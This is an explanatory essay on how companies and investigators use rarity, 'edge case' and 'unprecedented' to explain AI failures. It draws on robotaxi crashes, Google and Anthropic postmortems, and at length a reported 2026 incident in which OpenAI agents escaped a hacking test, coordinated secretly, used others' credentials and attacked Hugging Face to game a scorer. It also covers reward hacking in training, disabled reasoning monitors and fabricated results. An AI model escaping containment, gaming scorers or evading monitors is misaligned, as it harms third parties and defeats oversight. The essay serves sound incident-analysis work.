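# Rarity as an explanation in AI incident investigations

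## What does it mean to blame an AI failure on rarity?

A rarity attribution explains an accident by saying that the event was improbable, novel or exceptional. After an AI system causes harm, people may call the event unprecedented, isolated or an "edge case", meaning a situation at or beyond the limits of what engineers built or trained the system to handle. People can explain any AI system's failure this way, but much of the vocabulary comes from work on driverless cars, where engineers have argued about unusual situations for years.

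Suppose a driverless taxi nears a crossing on a wet afternoon and a child in a yellow raincoat steps out. The car's perception software, which turns sensor readings into a list of objects, classifies the child as a road sign, and the car does not brake. In the July 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, asks whether the raincoat is an edge case. The scene is invented, but Koopman's team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or in construction zones.

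### What an investigation is for

An incident investigation gathers evidence about a harmful event, works out how it happened and usually recommends changes. Under international aviation rules, its sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, sea and rail accidents, works under that rule. The bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) explains that its investigators do not judge whether a person acted acceptably, so that people have less reason to withhold information.

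Police, courts and some regulators investigate the same accidents for a different purpose, to establish who should answer for the harm. A company that expects a lawsuit investigates partly to prepare its legal defence. Negligence liability depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable, so engineers' findings could also become evidence. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, writes that the effort to collect safety data has probably reached an impasse, and that companies need to bring their legal and engineering departments closer together.

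How useful "it was rare" is as an explanation depends on who is using it. An engineer trying to prevent the next accident can use it only if it helps decide what to fix, while a defence lawyer may build most of a case on it. With AI incidents, the purpose of an investigation is often unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) puts the policy goal first among seven choices facing designers of a reporting system. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no consensus on whether a report should support a causal analysis or merely flag an event for someone else to examine.

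### Incidents, near misses, hazards and causes

If the robotaxi hits the child, the event is an incident, because an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If the child jumps back in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some conditions. Both cases involve the same hazard, a car on public roads whose software does not recognise people in yellow, and it was present on every dry day before the accident.

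Robotaxis have had both collisions and near misses with children. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the light was good. In San Francisco a Waymo car narrowly missed a toddler in a crosswalk. Koopman says of near misses that "getting lucky doesn't scale." OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, classes the San Francisco event as a "hazard". OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as requiring actual harm, while an "AI hazard" includes any event that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a near miss. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, and legal definitions differ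 from both. The choice of definition affects claims of rarity, because a company that counts only collisions will report fewer failures than one that also counts near misses, even if their cars drive the same way.

An accident's causes need separate names too. The proximate cause is the event or action immediately before the harm, such as the car failing to brake. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm possible or more likely but was not enough to cause it, such as training images that contained no rain. The root cause is the earliest cause in the chain that investigators name and propose to remove. How far back they trace the chain is partly a choice, so one investigator might stop at the missing images and another at the decision to collect data only in dry months. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT lecture notes, warns of "root cause seduction",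 in which assuming that a root cause exists gives investigators an illusion of control, and they fix symptoms while the same accident keeps happening.

ATSB prefers not to rank causes. For each candidate factor, it asks whether, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or been as severe, or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. It defines "probably" as more than 66 per cent. Used alone, a test of this kind would also count coincidences. In ATSB's example, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it later collides with a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been punctual, but ATSB leaves the lateness out because it did not increase risk. The same reasoning excludes the fact that the child in the raincoat reached the crossing at that second, which makes the accident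 look wildly improbable but doesn't identify anything to repair.

### Three senses of "edge case"

In its oldest sense, an edge case is an extreme input. Engineers test a machine at the largest and smallest values it should accept because faults tend to show up there. *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the term similarly, as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario", such as very low visibility. A corner case combines several such values. BSI's first version, from January 2020, defined an edge case as a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge the capabilities of the system. By June 2020, the definition no longer mentioned the system and covered only the parameter value.

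In ordinary industry talk, an edge case is a rare situation, whether or not any quantity is at its limit. The chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* and found no unified definition and no numerical threshold for how rare a situation must be. The definition they adopt also covers situations that are new but not rare, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on the roads.

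*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Safe Autonomy, 2019), an excerpt from a paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, gives an influential earlier definition of an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. In this definition, "rare" generally means that the situation happens often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem, though the designers had not captured it. So among safety engineers the term already implies that the situation will come up again. A press officer who says "edge case" to reassure people is using the term in nearly the opposite sense.

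The sense that matters most for machine learning is a situation under-represented in the training data. Koopman illustrates it with a plot of road conditions where the training examples form two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A frozen road lies far outside both. A road still damp after rain lies between them, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. No driver would call a damp road extreme, but in slides from the same year Koopman (2026) says that what people think is rare or extreme is irrelevant, and that anything the AI is not trained on is an edge case.

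A common object can be an edge case for a machine. Koopman's examples include high-visibility vests, if a company's test cars avoided construction zones, and shorts in winter. Ordinary things can also combine into an edge case. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set will include people, poles and signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

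The same event can be rare in one of these senses and not in another. Tech Brew reports that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, do not count as edge cases because they are relatively common. Under Koopman's definition, a school bus does count if the software had too few examples to learn from. The raincoat is not an extreme value of anything, and it is rare in a desert city but ordinary outside a school in a wet one. In both places, it was missing from the training data.

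Koopman takes the training-data sense too far. He argues that unless some equipment was defective, a driverless car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, something it was under-trained on. He expects objections, and a good one is that if every mistake is an edge case, calling a mistake an edge case doesn't explain it. The definition does help investigators in one way, because it attributes the mistake to a gap in the product, which the company can look for, rather than to outside conditions such as the weather.

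### Four claims in one phrase

A company that blames an accident on an "unprecedented edge case" may be making as many as four claims: that the event is infrequent, that it has not happened before, that nobody could have foreseen it, and that nothing in the system produced it. Each claim needs different evidence, but a company can document that an event is infrequent and leave its audience to assume the rest. Koopman makes a similar complaint, that public relations departments use "edge case" as "a deflection excuse for an embarrassing news story".

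**The event is infrequent.** This takes a count of events and a measure of exposure, the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred. Miles driven is a poor measure for the raincoat, because the software can misread a yellow coat only when it meets one. The company also has to choose a reference class, the set of similar events against which to count this one. Children in yellow raincoats and red boots among reflected red lights make a tiny class; pedestrians whom the software failed to recognise make a much larger one. Anything becomes rare if the description has enough detail in it. An average can mislead as well. Every car in a fleet carries the same software defects, as the Safe Autonomy excerpt points out, and odd conditions such as a blizzard or Halloween costumes reach many cars at once. The first wet morning of the school term would do the same. (How many small risks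 add up to a large one is a matter of arithmetic.)

Suppose, though, that the robotaxi works in a city where it hardly ever rains, and that the failure is infrequent by any sensible count. The company's logs may still contain two earlier misreadings, its engineers may have known of the problem, and the cause may still be the training data, in which case only the claim that the failure is infrequent would be true.

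**It has not happened before.** Checking this claim requires a search of the company's own logs, near misses, complaints, and other operators' reports. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, sent the US road safety regulator a letter detailing 19 occasions since the start of the 2025–26 school year on which a Waymo car had illegally passed one of its school buses, and an Atlanta television station had aired video of another. After that letter, a further case could not be called unprecedented. Finding no earlier case is weaker evidence than finding one, because it may only mean that nobody was looking. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

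A failure can be unprecedented without being infrequent or hard to foresee. If the company launches in a rainy city in October, its system may misread a raincoat for the first time on the first wet school run, and misread another an hour later.

**Nobody could have foreseen it.** Evidence on this claim has to date from before the accident, because hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known, distorts what people say afterwards. One earlier document can disprove the claim, and there are several about yellow clothing. In 2020 Ansys, a simulation software company, described in its magazine a detector that had reliably found pedestrians along a city street and then missed a construction worker, because its training data held no neon yellow vests. In 2025 the American motoring association AAA tested automatic emergency braking at night with pedestrians in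 high-visibility clothing. The clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Anyone who had read either account could have predicted trouble with people in bright yellow, though not with this particular child at this crossing.

To support the claim, a company would have to show that it had tested widely, for example in rain with people in many kinds of clothing. Suppose it had, and the software fails only on the sheen of one particular fabric. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that, but the defect is still in the software, and the failure will be frequent if the season's best-selling raincoat is made of that fabric.

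Calling a situation an "edge case" is hard to reconcile with claiming that nothing in the system produced the failure. On the Safe Autonomy account, an edge case is a situation that unexpectedly triggers an existing defect in the system's requirements, design or implementation. The excerpt's example is a light haze that a human driver would find unremarkable but that makes perception fail. The haze triggers the failure, but the weakness is in the software. Investigators can test for such a weakness by changing one detail and keeping the rest the same. If the accident involved a child in a yellow coat, they can repeat the scene with the same child, crossing and rain but a blue coat. If the software recognises the child in blue but not in yellow, something in the system helped to produce the accident, however rarely children wear yellow.

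Sometimes no system could have responded in time, even though the event was not rare, unprecedented or unforeseeable. Children often run into the road, and driving instructors warn learners about it. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van two metres ahead of a self-driving car. The software identifies the child at once and the car brakes as hard as it can, but no car could stop in that distance at that speed. Investigators would still have to ask why the car was going that fast past a row of parked vans.

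## Do AI companies explain failures as rare, and does the explanation hold?

AI companies explain failures as rare, though often in a statement that also admits a fault in the product. Two cases have a public record long enough to compare the company's first explanation with later findings. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Both events were unusual, but reviewers later found weaknesses in each case that already existed and did not depend on the unusual circumstances.

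### Uncommon queries and ordinary mistakes

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of bad ones, including a tip to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza and advice to eat rocks. Google told reporters that the examples mostly came from "uncommon queries". Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a blog post, *AI Overviews: About last week*, that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat. She added that Google had found breaches of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview.

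That figure covers only content policy violations, and Reid gave no rate for wrong answers. A summary that recommends glue is wrong whether or not it breaks a policy. The post does describe weaknesses in the product. The system had drawn on satire and forum jokes, and Google restricted its use of both. Few people will ask about eating rocks, but many will ask questions that someone on a forum has answered with a joke.

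Two reviews from 2025 rely much less on rarity as an explanation. After OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT that April, the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI traced the problem to its own decisions. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests looked good, and it later called that the wrong decision.

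*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, attributes several weeks of worse answers from its Claude models to three software bugs. Anthropic could have called one of them rare, because at first it sent only about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic then raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The bug also affected some users more than these percentages suggest, because once one of their requests had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Anthropic wrote that its own tests had missed the decline that users were reporting.

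### The Cruise dragging

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first press statement focused on the other driver and the robotaxi's hard braking, and left out the dragging.

In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It told the US road safety regulator that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a wide range suggests that Cruise had little to base it on. If each of the 950 cars drove 30,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 28.5 million miles and have between about three such collisions a year and one every three and a half years. Cruise hoped to run a much larger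 fleet, which would have more collisions at the same rate per mile.

The recall notice also described a software fault that, after certain collisions, made the car try to pull over when it should have stayed put. Cruise commissioned outside reviews of the crash from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published them in January 2024. Exponent found that the car pulled over because it had wrongly registered the impact as a side collision. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

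Bad luck explains a good deal of the first impact but much less of the dragging, which required only a person on the ground next to a car whose software had lost track of her. A cyclist who falls against the car could end up in the same position, with no hit-and-run driver involved. Cruise's estimate may have been right for collisions closely resembling this one, but it depends on which collisions count as "similar". The company could have counted every collision after which a car might start moving without its software having located the person.

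Quinn Emanuel reviewed what Cruise had told regulators and blamed the company's failure to tell them plainly about the dragging on poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. Without knowing about the dragging, regulators would have been assessing a collision that another driver had largely caused.

### "Unprecedented" at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. They had escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging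 Face to try to pass the test.

OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", and a spokesperson used the word again three days later in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). But in its first statement, OpenAI also predicted that such incidents would become more commonplace. So it claimed that nothing like this had happened before, but did not claim that such incidents would be rare in the future.

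The claim is well supported if it is about scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes the scale and complexity as unprecedented. It was written by researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

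Smaller events of the same kind had already happened, and OpenAI's staff knew about some of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the day before the July announcement OpenAI described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a fuller history.

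| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another during training | The report gives no response at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this, and the message board, at about that time |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert inside the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
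| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff took the service offline and made repairs; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 19 July | Set off another alert | OpenAI investigated and made the connection with Hugging Face the next day |

In May, seven weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI agents working on an unrelated task found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to set up a page on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are linked, but the earlier one shows that its models would use strangers' accounts at the company even before they did so on a large scale in July.

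Some of this is clearer in hindsight, since an agent's note asking for a missing file is easy to overlook in an enormous training run. The 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because responders worked out at the time that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or grasp its significance, so part of the failure was that this information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

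OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The difference may matter in court. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week.

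### A rare combination of common things

The technical report's second appeal to rarity is more ambitious than the first. OpenAI describes the models' behaviour as part of an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists three events: the test contained impossible tasks, the models persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments.

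None of the three conditions was rare in this test. About 22 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898) had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI's models rarely gave up on tasks, and the company had allowed some of them to reason far more than it allows for customers. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

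The three conditions were also linked, with one leading to another, so they were more likely to coincide than independent uncommon events would be. METR found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat, and so came across other agents, usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures support this, since 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. An agent's chance of joining in could also rise with the difficulty of its task and the length of its reasoning. An engineer who had known about all three conditions in June would have had reason to expect them to occur together.

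OpenAI also found that training had encouraged the behaviour. Models learn partly by reinforcement, in which software scores their attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing the original, got access to the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for the break-in and found that probing of off-limits systems had increased during one run. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level overall, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, had risen sharply. OpenAI says that improvised collaboration occurred only in "rare cases" during training. That is little reassurance, because training was rewarding the behaviour and could make it more common.

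The frequency also depended on settings that OpenAI chose. The company runs monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI's researchers had improved the monitoring with knowledge of the incident. In a separate experiment, the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software set-up it uses for ChatGPT customers.

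OpenAI removed some protections to measure what the models could do at their most capable. That reason does not obviously apply to a monitor that only observes. If a change of set-up can alter the failure rate a hundredfold, a failure that is rare among customers may be common in the laboratory, so a company that calls a failure rare has to say which setting it means.

### How far outsiders could check

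Most of the evidence against OpenAI's explanation of its failures as rare comes from OpenAI itself. This makes its admissions of missed warnings more believable, since it had little to gain from inventing them. It also means that outsiders have not checked much of the account, although OpenAI says external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

METR had a narrower job. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had taken out of use. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the origins of the behaviour, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.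 METR can therefore say very little about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, though it can say a lot about how the agents organised it.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR warns that they made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR also says that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure in the report.

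Even this limited inquiry corrected a common account of why the agents broke in. Many people thought they wanted to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI had said in July that the models were after solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained those answers. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

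### An ordinary security failure?

A different objection to calling the failures "unprecedented" is that the underlying fault was old. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. On this view, it hardly matters how remarkable the models were, because a laboratory that runs hacking tests on a system connected even indirectly to the internet should expect something to get out.

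OpenAI's remedies give this argument some support. Stronger isolation, tighter control of internet access, overlapping safeguards and faster alerts are familiar security measures, and OpenAI writes that the core fundamentals of security remain as vital as ever. However, the agents used previously unreported flaws in supporting software. A standard cannot require a company to repair an unknown flaw, but it can require the company to design its systems so that one such flaw is not enough to cause a failure. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue also did not depend on any unknown flaw.

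Other researchers think ordinary security will not be enough. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they expect similar incidents even with better controls, as agents become more capable. The two sides disagree about what to fix, but neither gives any reason to treat the event as a fluke. Any laboratory with a badly built test environment is exposed if Thallam is right, and so are laboratories with well-built ones if the other researchers are right.

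Events since July fit either view. Axios reported that within weeks Anthropic and Meta had both said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which a leading company's agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. That category is broad, and making up a result is very different from attacking another company. Still, these cases make it difficult to treat the July break-in as an isolated case of misbehaviour, even if nothing else on its scale has come to light.

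### What the larger datasets cover

A few well-documented cases cannot show how often companies explain failures as rare. The closest thing to a survey of company responses is *When AI Fails, What's Next?* by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026). They took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract the actions that people and organisations took in response. They then sorted the responses in 6,893 entries into 32 types, including product restrictions, lawsuits, compensation and investigations.

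One type covers denial and avoidance and accounts for 288 of nearly 24,000 labels, or about 1.2 per cent. The researchers apply this label when a company publicly rejects responsibility, denies the harm, refuses to act, or avoids the matter through silence or delay. A company that calls a failure isolated and fixes it has done none of these things, so only the fix would be labelled. The 1.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often companies blame rarity, and would probably be far too low as an estimate of it.

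The theory of crisis communication that Popchanovska and colleagues draw on distinguishes between strategies that deny a crisis, those that diminish it through excuses and justifications, and those that rebuild trust through apology and compensation. "This was an isolated case" fits best among the excuses, but the new taxonomy has no separate type for them.

The method would also miss many such statements. The researchers used one article per incident, usually the first that a collection listed, and a company's considered explanation may come months later. A second model rated 86.7 per cent of a sample of 375 extracted statements as faithful to the article. Most of the errors omitted a hedge or the name of whoever had made the claim. Those omissions matter little in a count of product withdrawals, but a study of explanations depends on such details. Popchanovska and colleagues write that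 many prominent AI failures are symptoms of deeper weaknesses and not isolated incidents, but this is a premise of their paper that they did not test.

Company filings are another source of evidence, because US-listed companies must tell investors about important events and risks. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed companies, and then searched each company's filings from the twelve months after each incident.

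Companies specifically disclosed only four of the 307 incidents (1.3 per cent) in their filings. Another three appeared through a directly related legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the filings contained general language about AI risk, but that language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 cases. The few substantive disclosures mostly concerned money and formal legal proceedings. They included Cruise, with a reported financial effect of about $478 million, and the property company Zillow, with about $304 million. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies disclosed more severe incidents more often, though seven disclosures are too few to settle that.

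These figures do not show that the companies broke any rule. Securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and an incident can hurt someone badly without affecting the accounts of a company the size of Alphabet, which had 86 of the 307 incidents. The sample also leaves out private companies and any failure that never reached the news. A company that leaves an incident out of its filings is not claiming that such failures are rare, but the omission can have a similar effect, because an investor who reads only the filings will see AI failure described almost entirely as something that might happen.

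Other studies of filings suggest that companies are writing more about AI risk without becoming much more specific. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, but many disclosures were generic or gave few details of how the company was addressing the risk. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings of the type used to announce significant events and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive.

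### Counting rarity attributions

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often companies explain AI incidents as rare. Such a count would be feasible, but it would have to start from a random sample of incidents. Searching the news for "unprecedented" or "isolated" would turn up plenty of examples but wouldn't show how many companies had said something else or nothing at all. A sample of 300 would be enough for a rough answer. If companies had explained one in ten of those incidents as rare, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way.

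For each incident, the researchers would need the company's own statements at several fixed points, perhaps in the first week, after three months and in any final report. OpenAI's explanation changed between July and August, so anyone who looked only at its first statement would have missed both the "rare and unexpected confluence" and the admissions published alongside it. The researchers would also need to record when a company said nothing, so that they did not count its silence as candour.

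Two people should then code each statement independently, without knowing what later investigations found. They should distinguish between different claims of rarity. Google's "uncommon queries" is about how often something happens, OpenAI's first "unprecedented" is about whether it had happened before, and OpenAI's "unexpected" confluence is about whether the company foresaw it. The coders should separately record whether the company also named a cause inside its product or organisation, because Google, Cruise and OpenAI all did.

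Checking whether the claims were true would take much longer. Companies hold nearly all the evidence, and most incidents would have to be recorded as "unresolved".

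## Why do investigations stop at "unprecedented"?

Investigators can always ask what lay behind a cause, so every investigation ends when someone decides to stop. Research on accidents suggests several reasons why people stop early and settle for describing how unusual the event was. Most of that research comes from older industries such as nuclear power and spaceflight, and none of it examined how AI companies explain their failures, so applying it to them is an inference.

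### Stop rules

After an accident, investigators trace causes backwards from the harm. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that they need a pragmatic "stop rule" to end the search. They tend to stop at a cause that is familiar enough to pass as an explanation and that they know how to fix. An engineer who manages training data may stop at a gap in the data, while someone who supervises a robotaxi company's remote staff may stop at a missed procedure.

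This rule should keep investigators from stopping at "unprecedented", which describes an unfamiliar event and suggests no remedy. But a company's explanation often combines a familiar cause with a claim that the event was rare. Suppose investigators of the raincoat accident find that the software misread a yellow coat, and engineers add pictures of yellow coats to the training data. The investigators stop there because the cause is familiar and the remedy is cheap. They still have not explained why the company collected no data in the rain or why its tests missed the problem. Calling the accident an "edge case" makes those questions seem unnecessary.

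Investigation manuals also affect where investigations stop, because each one assumes a model of how accidents happen. Researchers who compared several manuals found that all used "complex linear" models, in which multiple lines of cause and effect combine to produce an accident. The causes investigators found reflected the model they started with, a pattern the researchers called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Organisations then typically treated those causes as the specific problems to fix.

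An AI company's incident form could have the same effect. If the form lists only software bugs, customer misuse, equipment faults and "other", an investigator whose model misread an ordinary scene has no specific category for the cause and can simply write "edge case" under "other". The company's statistics may then be misleading, because they will include many edge cases and few failures of data collection.

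Finding a cause doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Earlier researchers blamed cognitive and political biases, but Lundberg (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, argues that the influences are more extensive. Modern accident models focus on conditions in the organisation where an accident happened, and Lundberg points out that such conditions also affect the investigation. An investigator with a week to finish a report has a reason to stop at the training data even if the manual encourages a wider search.

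### How earlier events stop counting as precedents

A company can call an accident unprecedented only if it regards every earlier event as different, and it can always find some difference. Safety researchers use the phrase "distancing through differencing" for the habit of dwelling on how the people, place or circumstances of someone else's accident differ from one's own.

Their case study examined a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance on a clean-room machine at a large factory making high-technology products. Safety systems detected the fire, cut off the flow of chemicals and put the fire out. Managers, safety officers and workers had all taken a narrow view of an earlier precursor event. The organisation was effective by almost every standard, so the researchers could not simply blame poor management. The habit can therefore occur in a good organisation, but one case is not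 enough to establish how common it is.

AI developers can easily find differences between their own work and that of a laboratory that had an incident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff at another laboratory could truthfully have said that they never ran 1,200 agents in one test. That difference affects how large a break-in might become, but it matters much less to whether a single agent could get out of their own test environment.

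When companies want approval for a product, they may instead emphasise its similarity to earlier ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had key differences, which Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A company will overestimate its safety if it counts past successes with similar systems but dismisses past failures because the systems differed. Investigators can check whether the company applied the same standard of similarity to both.

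People also overlook precedents in which luck prevented harm. The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments in which participants judged the manager of a space project that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants tended to rate the lucky manager much like the successful one, although the manager's decisions were the same in every version. People who knew of earlier near misses were also more willing to choose a risky option, apparently because the good outcomes made the danger feel smaller. The projects were imaginary, so the experiments are better evidence that this tendency exists than of how strong it is inside a company.

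The same reasoning could affect the robotaxi company's logs. Suppose a car misreads a child in yellow on two trips, and both times the child stays on the pavement. An engineer may record both trips as uneventful, or even count them as evidence that the car copes with rain. When a third child steps into the road, nobody remembers a precedent because the earlier trips were not filed as failures.

### Normalisation of deviance

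Over several years, a group can come to accept a warning that would have alarmed its members at the start. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. The immediate cause was a rubber O-ring that failed to seal a joint in cold weather. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely.

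The process is gradual. Engineers notice a small amount of damage that the design does not allow for, study it and find a reason to think the risk acceptable. The next flight succeeds, so they come to expect that damage. They then compare further damage with the last case they accepted, when they should compare it with the original design, which allowed none. By the time of the accident, the records contain a series of approved exceptions, so managers can believe they had no warning even if nobody hid anything.

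Kroll and colleagues summarise Vaughan as finding that social, organisational, economic and political conditions obscured the safety concerns, and that some people across NASA and its contractors had known of the risk. Her explanation does not depend on reckless individuals. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had also come off on earlier flights. The board that investigated Columbia traced both accidents to NASA's organisation as well as to the hardware, which suggests the agency had not learned enough from the first.

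Kroll and colleagues apply this history to AI. They argue that disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and Fukushima are commonly mistaken for freak accidents, and that people knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a software-controlled hospital radiation machine that caused several deaths and injuries in the 1980s. People discounted the incidents because they were overconfident in the machine's design.

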